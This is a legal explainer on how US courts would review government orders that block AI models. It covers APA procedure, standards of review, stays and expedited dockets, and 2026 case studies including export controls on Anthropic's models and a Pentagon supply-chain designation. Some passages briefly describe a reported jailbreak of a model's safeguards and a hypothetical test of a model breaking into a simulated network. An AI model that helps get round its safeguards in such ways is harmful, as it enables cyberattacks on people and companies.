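# Expedited judicial review when the US government disapproves an AI model: procedure and standard of review

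## What a disapproval is and how US courts review one

In judicial review of agency action, a US federal court decides whether an agency acted lawfully. A company can seek review when an agency refuses to license its product or orders the product off the market. Contested cases often take most of a year and sometimes much longer, so Congress and the courts have created ways to hear some of them sooner, called expedited review. Speed is particularly important to AI developers, the companies that train AI models, because a competitor's newer model can overtake theirs while a case is pending.

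A developer whose model the government blocks needs to know which court will hear a challenge, how soon that court can act, and what the developer must prove. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Most of the answers therefore come from general law, especially the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the default rules for how agencies act and how courts review their actions.

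Congress may yet write more specific rules. Members introduced two AI bills in July 2026 (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). The FRONTIER Act addresses transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. In September, Stan reported on a Senate draft that would expressly authorize the government to block models (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on December 1 that it was still unclear what shape the new majority's work on AI would take (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

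### Refusals, suspensions and informal pressure

Here, a disapproval means any federal decision that stops a developer from releasing or running a model. It can be a refused approval, an order suspending a model, or informal pressure. The form it takes largely determines who is harmed by delay.

An agency can refuse approval only if a law requires approval in the first place. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls such a scheme approval regulation and describes three existing versions: the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. In each, the company must demonstrate safety before it can go to market, so delay hurts the company whether or not the agency is right about the danger. Leaving an application undecided has the same effect as refusing it. If a judge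 pauses a refusal, the developer still has no approval, so a quick court order is of limited help. Mark and Scher argue that no agency could build a scheme like this for AI out of its existing powers. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight, so Congress would have to pass a law.

A suspension order reverses the starting position, because the developer may lawfully run its model until the agency acts. If the model is dangerous, the public bears that risk while officials gather evidence. Once the order takes effect, the burden shifts to the developer and its customers. A judge who pauses the order immediately returns the model to service, so the decision on interim relief can matter more than the final judgment. Officials can also restrict a model under a law written for another purpose,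 as they did with export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Informal pressure is harder to identify. An official asks the developer to hold a model back for a few weeks, perhaps hinting at government contracts. The developer bears all the losses from waiting, and nobody in government has to sign an order or record a reason. If the developer complies, the government can later argue that the company chose to wait. Of the three situations, this is the one in which a developer is most likely to be denied judicial review, because of the text of the APA.

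### The route through the APA

A challenger first has to identify the right court. The APA's review provisions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. Under section 703 of that title, the challenger goes to whichever court a specific statute names. If no statute names one, the challenger can bring any suitable form of action in a court of competent jurisdiction. In practice, that means a federal trial court, either the DC district court or, usually, the one where the developer is based.

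Unless another statute provides for review, section 704 lets the developer challenge only "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in a court". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it marks the end of the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A signed suspension order will normally meet this test, while a phone call normally won't. The result is less certain for a temporary order that the agency describes as a first step towards a real decision, because section 704 postpones review of preliminary and intermediate steps until the final action.

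Section 704 favours developers by letting them sue without first using an agency's internal appeal, unless the agency has a rule requiring that appeal and suspends its decision while the appeal is pending. If an agency never decides, section 706(1) lets a court compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

The judge then works from the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had before it when it decided. When a case goes straight from an agency to the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court above the DC district court, the record consists of the order, the findings or report behind it, and the pleadings, evidence and proceedings before the agency, according to the court's handbook for lawyers (DC Circuit, 2025). The parties or the court can correct or supplement the record later. At first the agency files only a certified index, which is due within 40 days unless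 a statute or the court sets another date. It therefore helps a developer to get its own test results into the agency's file before the decision, though it may have no chance to do so before an emergency order.

Section 706(2) lists the grounds on which a court must set an agency's action aside:

- it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law";
- it violates the Constitution;
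- it goes beyond the agency's statutory authority;
- the agency skipped a procedure that the law requires;
- it lacks substantial evidence, in cases that rest on the record of a formal hearing;
- the facts do not warrant it, in the rare cases where the court tries the facts itself.

The court must also take account of "prejudicial error", so a slip that made no difference will not sink the order.

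Courts review some of these grounds more closely than others. Judges decide questions of law for themselves, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge will therefore decide independently whether the law covers a developer's model, but if the developer argues that the agency misread a safety test, the judge will mainly check whether the agency was unreasonable. Good lawyers will probably lead with arguments about the agency's authority and procedure, even when the developer's main objection is to the science.

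If the developer wins, the court usually sets the decision aside and sends the matter back to the agency, which may then reach the same result with better reasons. Courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency repairs it. A developer that successfully challenges a refused application generally gets a new decision, which may also be unfavourable. The APA provides no money damages, so a developer gets no compensation for time lost to an unlawful order.

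### One test result under three standards

The standard of review determines how closely the judge examines the technical evidence. A hypothetical case shows the differences. An agency runs a model ten times against a simulated company network, with the model's safeguards off, and the model breaks in three times. The agency suspends the model, saying that criminals could use it against real companies. Before the decision, the developer had submitted ten runs of its own with the safeguards on, and the model never broke in.

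Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the default standard under the APA. The court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and reasonably explained its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed typical failures, such as relying on factors Congress did not intend, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, or offering an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. So the judge would want to know why the agency relied on runs without safeguards. If the agency wrote that attackers had stripped similar safeguards from earlier models, and cited instances, the judge would probably uphold the order, even if he or she would have weighed the evidence differently. If the agency never mentioned the developer's ten runs, the order would be at real risk of being set aside, even though the three break-ins really happened.

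Under the substantial-evidence test, the court considers whether a reasonable person could reach a finding of fact on this record. Here the finding is that the model can break into company networks. Three successful runs out of ten would probably support it. The developer's results do not defeat the finding by themselves, since reasonable people can draw different conclusions from mixed evidence. But the three successes might not support the finding if the logs showed that a tester had left an administrator's password in the simulated network on each of those runs.

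In de novo review, the court decides the question afresh, without deferring to the agency's answer. The judge could hear experts from both sides, order new runs with the safeguards on, and conclude that the danger was too small to justify the disapproval. A developer would like this standard most, but the APA almost never provides for it on questions of fact, so Congress would have to write it into a statute.

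The two deferential standards, arbitrary-and-capricious and substantial-evidence review, are closer than their names suggest. In a 1984 case brought by the Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, the DC Circuit held, in an opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia, that both require the same amount of factual support. On that reading, the substantial-evidence provision adds a requirement that the support be in the closed record of the hearing. Both standards differ more from de novo review, especially when an agency is making predictions at the edge of science, where judges have been most deferential since a 1983 nuclear waste case.

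### How long an ordinary case takes

In the year to June 2026, the median civil case in the DC district court took 7.1 months from filing to disposition, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). That is close to the national median of 6.9 months, but it is a poor guide to how long a developer's challenge would take, because it includes cases that the parties settled or dropped. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025) reports that, in the year to September 2025, cases that ended without any court action took a median of 5.4 months, and cases in which the court acted before the pretrial stage took 8.8 months. A challenge under the APA is more like the second group, since a judge normally decides it from written filings. Some cases take much longer, and 19.7% of the court's pending civil cases in June 2026 were more than three years old. The caseload profile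 also gives a median of 66.4 months for civil cases that reach trial, but few APA cases do.

In the year to June 2026, the median appeal in the DC Circuit took 10.9 months from notice of appeal to disposition, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026). U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* (2025) covers the time in the lower court and on appeal together, for the year ending September 2025. The median civil appeal that the DC Circuit decided on the merits that year, excluding prisoners' cases, ended 27.5 months after the original filing in the lower court.

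Some statutes send challenges to an agency's decision straight to a court of appeals instead of a trial court. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025) gives a median of 17.1 months from docketing to decision for agency cases that the DC Circuit decided on the merits in the same year. Briefing took about seven months, the wait for oral argument about four, and the decision after argument nearly six. On these figures, direct filing saves around ten months in a dispute that would otherwise go through both courts, but takes longer in one that the district court would have ended. The comparison is rough because the 17.1 months rests on 86 cases and the two groups contain different mixes of disputes.

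### Interim relief

Even the faster of these timetables is too slow for a company whose product is off the market, so the first serious dispute is usually over a stay, which suspends the effect of the agency's decision while the case goes on. Under section 705 of the APA, the agency may postpone its own action if it finds that justice so requires. A reviewing court may also postpone the action's effective date, or preserve the parties' status or rights, "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury".

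Courts apply a four-factor test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009); FindLaw carries the opinion. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the country while an appeals court reviewed an order for his removal. The government argued that he had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the order was unlawful. The Court refused to go that far, because a judge would then have to settle the merits in a hurry, when the whole point of a stay is to buy time to decide properly. It kept the traditional questions:

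1. Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
2. Will the applicant suffer irreparable injury without a stay?
3. Will a stay substantially injure the other parties?
4. Where does the public interest lie?

The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility is not enough to satisfy either. When the government is the opposing party, the last two merge.

A preliminary injunction requires much the same showing as a stay, though it directs a party's conduct rather than only suspending the order's legal force. In the leading case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required proof that irreparable injury is likely. Judges in the DC Circuit had earlier used a "sliding scale", which let a very strong showing on one factor make up for a weak showing on another. According to a 2018 ruling from within the circuit, some appeals judges believed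 *Winter* had ended that practice, but the appeals court had not yet needed to decide.

Many applicants fail to show irreparable injury. An opinion from the DC Circuit (2025) calls it a "necessary prerequisite". Without an injury that is "certain and great", the judges need not consider the other factors, and a strong case on the merits cannot make up for its absence. Under *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), which that opinion cites, financial loss alone does not ordinarily qualify, although a loss that threatens the company's existence can. A start-up with one model would find such a threat easier to show than a large laboratory that can keep selling its previous version. Both could argue that their losses are irreparable because the government will never pay damages and no later judgment can restore a lead over competitors. Government lawyers could respond that the developer can release the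 model later, citing *Nken*, in which the Court held that removal from the country is not in itself irreparable because a person who wins can come back.

Officials could also point to the public interest. The Court accepted in *Nken* that the interest in carrying out a removal order is greater when the person is particularly dangerous, and the same reasoning could easily apply to a model that an agency has called a threat to life. Officials would still need to give specifics. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a case in which a district court had used section 705 to block the end of temporary protected status for a group of immigrants. The government asked the DC Circuit to lift the block during its appeal, and the judges refused by two votes to one. They found "generalized assertions" of intrusion on executive power weak compared with the immigrants' well-documented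 harms.

The odds of a stay are not good. Bloomberg Law's *D.C. Circuit's Opaque Approach on EPA Rules Perplexes Litigants* counted 18 requests since January 2016 for the DC Circuit to stay Environmental Protection Agency rules. The court denied 14 and rarely explained its decisions either way. Those rules covered whole industries, and a request to stay an order against one company's model might fare differently, but rulings without reasons offer little guidance. A DC Circuit rule requires applicants to discuss each of the four factors "with specificity".

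### What "expedited" means

A court can expedite a case even if it refuses to stay the challenged decision, which then remains in force during review. *Expediting Cases and Setting Deadlines for Court Actions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) defines expediting a case as handling it more quickly than ordinary procedures would, including by giving it priority over other cases. In a 2025 order in case No. 25-5152, the DC Circuit denied both an injunction and a section 705 stay but expedited the appeals and set a briefing schedule.

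Under the general rule, 28 U.S.C. § 1657, each federal court decides the order in which it hears civil cases, but it must expedite a few kinds, including any action for "temporary or preliminary injunctive relief" and any other action for which a party shows good cause. Good cause exists when a right under the Constitution or a federal statute is at stake and the facts indicate that the request to expedite has merit. Because *Nken* distinguishes stays from injunctions, a careful developer would ask for both.

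Congress wrote section 1657 in 1984 to remove special priorities for particular types of case. In its report on the bill, a House committee of the 98th Congress accepted advice from the judiciary and the administration to abolish nearly all of them. Witnesses had persuaded the committee that no one could say in advance which types of case should always come first. Judges now mostly have discretion over which cases to expedite, and they use it sparingly. The Justice Department's *Keeping Gov't Beholden, Inc. v. DOJ* (2017) summarises a ruling in which a DC district judge rejected a good-cause request in a suit over a former FBI director's emails. The standard is stricter on appeal. Government Executive (2018) reported that the DC Circuit refused to speed up the government's appeal in a dispute with federal employee unions because the government had not given "strongly compelling" reasons.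 Under the court's handbook, such reasons must show either that delay will cause irreparable injury and the decision is open to substantial challenge, or that the public or people outside the case have an unusual interest in a prompt ruling. A developer with millions of users might have a stronger argument on the second ground than on the first.

Congress can also call for faster review in a particular statute, and the Congressional Research Service has collected examples that vary in force. For certain challenges to fast-track removal orders, courts must "advance on the docket" (move the case up the queue) and expedite it "to the greatest possible extent". For some forest-clearing projects, Congress only encourages courts to act quickly. Other statutes set deadlines. In certain cases brought by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the appeals court must hear an appeal within 120 days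 and decide it within 180 days of the notice of appeal, though it may extend both deadlines if it finds that justice requires it. Of these examples, appeals during terrorism-support trials have the shortest deadlines, with four days to hear argument and four more to rule.

Under a tight deadline, lawyers may not have time to present a case properly or judges to consider it, and other litigants wait longer. In a dispute over a model, a four-day limit would leave little time for anyone to rerun a test. Most of the statutes in the Congressional Research Service's list of deadlines for judges attach no consequence to a missed date. The exception is the Speedy Trial Act, which lets a criminal defendant seek dismissal of the charges if the trial starts too late. A developer would get comparable protection only if Congress provided that a suspension lapses if the court misses its deadline, and the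 public would then bear the risk of a judge's delay.

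## The export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law, which governs what US companies may send abroad, to restrict two models made by Anthropic, one of the leading US developers. This was the first time the federal government had forced commercial AI models off the market, and none of the statutes that set deadlines for judges applied. Congress has exempted most decisions under export control law from the APA, so Anthropic and its customers had few grounds to challenge the restrictions in court.

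### From voluntary review to an order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The administration had cut this period from 90 days, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*.

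Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only the section on the framework, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, so the order didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls. A developer also couldn't sue to enforce the disclaimer, because section 5(c) says that the order creates no enforceable rights.

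Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer describes it as essentially the more restricted Mythos model with safeguards added. Within days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

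At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

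Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The list contained roughly 100 companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, according to Lau and colleagues. Lutnick also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them, according to DW.

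The withdrawal was conditional. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" and could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The exact terms of those commitments remained undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. By September relations had improved enough for Lutnick to say "We trust Anthropic" in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

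### What the government said the danger was

Lutnick and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the danger differently. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 12 June that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he said allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In Sacks's account, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export controls reluctantly when the company declined.

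The two accounts are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a criminal. But according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and UK governments and others, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a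 wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

A court could examine this dispute if it had an administrative record. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge would want to know why the department restricted Fable 5 if rival models could find the same flaws. The department might have a good answer, for instance that the jailbreak worked on far more dangerous tasks than the ones Anthropic saw. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the government published neither the demonstration nor any technical assessment of it. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July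 that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Officials had some reason for secrecy, since a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why they withheld the legal reasoning.

### Why the APA did not apply

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Applying one to every foreign user of an AI model was new.

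The power to impose these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*) exempts "the functions exercised" under the Act from most of the APA, including sections 701 to 706. A developer therefore can't sue under the APA, seek a stay under section 705 or rely on the grounds for review in section 706. It can't win by showing that officials ignored its test results or gave no sensible explanation.

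The exemption has two exceptions, both for proceedings to impose penalties, so Anthropic would have had to defy the order and risk prosecution before it could benefit from either. Congress presumably wanted officials to be able to stop a shipment to a hostile country without litigating first, but the exemption also covered an order that removed a product from the US market.

### Which claims remained

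A company can still argue that an agency acted ultra vires, meaning beyond the powers that Congress gave it, but the DC Circuit makes this argument very hard to win. The court's leading decision on the 2018 Act is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, written by Judge Katsas in 2022. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. In 2020 the Commerce Department accused it of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which generally bars the foreign companies listed from receiving US exports. Changji denied the allegation and sued.

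The court required a challenger to show three things:

- the statute rules out judicial review only by implication, not expressly;
- there is no other procedure for reviewing the claim;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Changji lost on the third. It argued that the provision creating the list mentions weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not human rights. The judges replied that another provision lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless some law prohibits it. They quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. They also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. Eleven days earlier, in FedEx's case, an opinion by Judge Millett (2022) for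 the same court had held that this demanding test applies even when Congress has withdrawn only APA review.

Anthropic would have had better arguments than Changji. Under the export regulations, a company that gives a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is exporting it only if the company releases the technology or its source code. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and that the military-intelligence rule Lutnick cited applies to specified countries, not to every foreigner. Officials could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein called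 the legal authority plausible but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

Anthropic might well have won if a judge had read the statute independently, but its prospects were much poorer under the ultra vires test. Several of its best points concern the department's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can ever support an ultra vires claim. He also refused to treat a pending bill as evidence that an agency lacked power under existing law, which would weaken any argument based on the House vote. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision against deferring to agencies, may not help Anthropic either, because it rests on section 706 of the APA.

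Constitutional claims also remain available, because section 4821 mentions only the APA and courts don't assume that Congress has blocked constitutional claims unless it says so clearly. The most natural one is due process, which normally entitles a company to know the case against it and to respond, either before the government acts or, in an emergency, soon afterwards. Anthropic could have argued that the evidence it was given in a phone call was not enough. If it had won, the court would probably have ordered the department to give it a proper chance to answer the allegation, and the department could then have kept the ban. A claim that the order was a prior restraint would have required a judge to treat the model's answers as protected speech. Because section 705 was unavailable, Anthropic would have needed a preliminary injunction to pause the order on any of these grounds.

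Anthropic's remaining option was to go to the department itself, either by applying for a licence or by appealing under the export regulations. The order would normally stay in force while an appeal was pending. Appeals go to the under secretary for export controls, Kessler, who would have been reviewing a decision signed by his own superior. Changji had petitioned the department, and it was still on the list when the DC Circuit ruled in July 2022, two years after the listing.

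### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic never sued over the export controls, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in the DC district court on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

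Legion needed standing to sue, which requires a real injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Anthropic would clearly have had standing, because Lutnick addressed the order to the company and threatened it with penalties. Legion also had a reasonable claim. Its Canadian developers were among the people Lutnick had barred, and it told the court that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The claim was weaker for its American staff, who lost access because Anthropic decided to switch the models off for everyone. Government lawyers could have argued that this was a private company's choice, but that would have been harder to argue because Anthropic made the choice under a 90-minute deadline.

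No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption. Legion could have tried to continue the case, because a defendant who voluntarily stops doing something must normally show that it won't start again, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But Legion had its software back and would have been paying for a difficult test case. It therefore remains undecided whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

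### What a court could have done in 18 days

The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June, less than half the time an agency in the DC Circuit normally has just to file the index to its record. No court could have reached a final judgment in that time, and Legion sued only a week before the controls ended.

A judge could have acted faster by issuing a temporary restraining order, which can pause a government decision within days while the court prepares for a fuller hearing. Anthropic would have had to request one almost immediately and persuade a judge over a weekend that it would probably win an ultra vires or constitutional claim against an order citing national security. Few judges would have granted the request that quickly. A preliminary injunction takes somewhat longer. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a San Francisco judge granted one on 26 March in a suit filed earlier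 that month, then delayed its effect for seven days so the government could appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). An injunction granted at a similar pace in June would have arrived at about the time Lutnick withdrew the controls.

An early hearing might still have been useful. The judge could have asked government lawyers to produce the evidence of the jailbreak, privately if necessary, and to explain why remote use was an export. A judge who found a serious legal problem could also have narrowed the order, for example by protecting Anthropic from penalties if it restored service to customers who proved they were US citizens. That would have reopened much of the US market without giving foreign users access.

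HSF Kramer concluded from the episode that negotiating with officials may bring faster and better results than suing them. The talks did change the government's position. White House officials had first told WIRED that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could bypass its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic said by the end of June that it had blocked the particular jailbreak and was working with other companies on a common scale of severity. But Anthropic negotiated without a credible threat to sue, and it accepted commitments that its customers and competitors cannot read.

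### GPT-5.6: a request in place of an order

OpenAI's experience that month is harder to fit into any form of judicial review. On 26 June, the day that Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government" and that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a wide release. The delay lasted about 12 days.

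No known order required OpenAI to comply with the request. The export control exemption would not have blocked a legal challenge, because nobody had invoked export controls, but the company would have struggled to show that a request it was free to refuse was a final agency action. The White House's science policy and cybersecurity offices took part in the discussions, and the government might have argued that White House staff who only advise the president are not an agency.

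OpenAI's best response would have been that the request was really a threat. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused to withdraw its models and had then lost them to an export order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that every frontier developer would have understood the message. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech they dislike. Such a claim doesn't require final agency action, but it does require evidence of coercion, and the concern here was apparently hacking rather than anyone's opinions. OpenAI's public statements describe cooperation. Altman complained about the result and, in a leaked memo, hoped for a more "sustainable" arrangement, but he didn't say that anyone had threatened the company. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 sooner would have had an even weaker case, because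 the customer would have had to prove that OpenAI didn't make its choice freely.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House says that it finalized the voluntary framework on 1 August, at the end of the 60 days, but it did not publish the text. Three days later, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked for the standards and legal authorities behind restrictions on models. They also asked whether an affected company would receive notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and an appeal (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

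Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, is seeking the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the same two White House offices, and moved for a preliminary injunction. The group's 2 September account lists the motion and its supporting declarations, but no ruling.

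If the suit succeeds, the agencies will have to release documents, probably without the classified parts, but the judge will not decide whether the framework is lawful. The documents could still help a developer in a later case, especially if they show that officials planned to penalize companies that declined to take part, because that would make a "request" look much more like a final decision.

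### Objections to the government's approach

The Center for American Progress calls the combination of export controls, limited previews and secret standards a licensing system that Congress never authorized. It worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political reasons. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

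Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar complaint from the opposite view of regulation. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* opposes requiring approval for AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, but argues that the present arrangement is worse, because a formal regulator would have to give public reasons, follow limits set by Congress, and allow a company to appeal. It also suggests that developers who skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The June episode is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government before release. Officials acted after the company refused to withdraw the models, which suggests that taking part in the tests offers little protection.

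The administration's strongest argument is the need for speed. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, each day of public access gave foreign intelligence services and criminals another chance to use it, and a public hearing would have drawn attention to the flaw. Neither critic really answers this, although a short emergency order followed by prompt review would address much of the concern. A proposal in War on the Rocks would put the burden of proof on the government, require independent validation and a written determination, and let orders lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Those deadlines would have to be only days long to affect a restriction as short as the one in June.

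## Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk, 2026

This dispute was about government purchasing. Anthropic could still release its models, and the public could use Claude, its main product, throughout. This report includes the dispute because an AI developer sued over a federal security judgement in two courts at once, and the dates show how fast the judges moved. The dispute began three months before the June export controls, which had a different legal basis.

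### The designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that if it did not agree by 5pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

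The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement and covers a risk from "any person". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

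### Why there were two cases

Congress named no special court for challenges under section 3252, so Anthropic could sue in the federal trial court in San Francisco, its home city. It challenged that designation and the two social-media directives there under the APA and the Constitution. The challenge to the section 4713 designation had to go straight to the DC Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, because section 1327 of Title 41 gives that court exclusive jurisdiction over such orders and bars any other judicial review of them.

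A company has 60 days from receiving notice to file its petition (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic received its notice on 4 March and filed both cases on 9 March.

Section 1327 mostly repeats the APA's grounds for holding an order unlawful. An order is unlawful if it is arbitrary or capricious, violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a required procedure. The main difference is that the order must also have substantial support in the administrative record as a whole or in classified information given to the court, so judges can uphold an order because of classified information that the company has never seen. The government must file everything the official relied on. The company receives the unclassified material, except anything that a privilege or another law protects. The judges read classified material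 privately, without the company's lawyers, and may not release it to the company even if the company wins. Section 1327 sets no deadline for a ruling and does not require the court to expedite the case, so Anthropic had to request expedited review.

### How quickly the judges ruled

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco district court | Preliminary injunction against both directives and the section 3252 designation | 17 |
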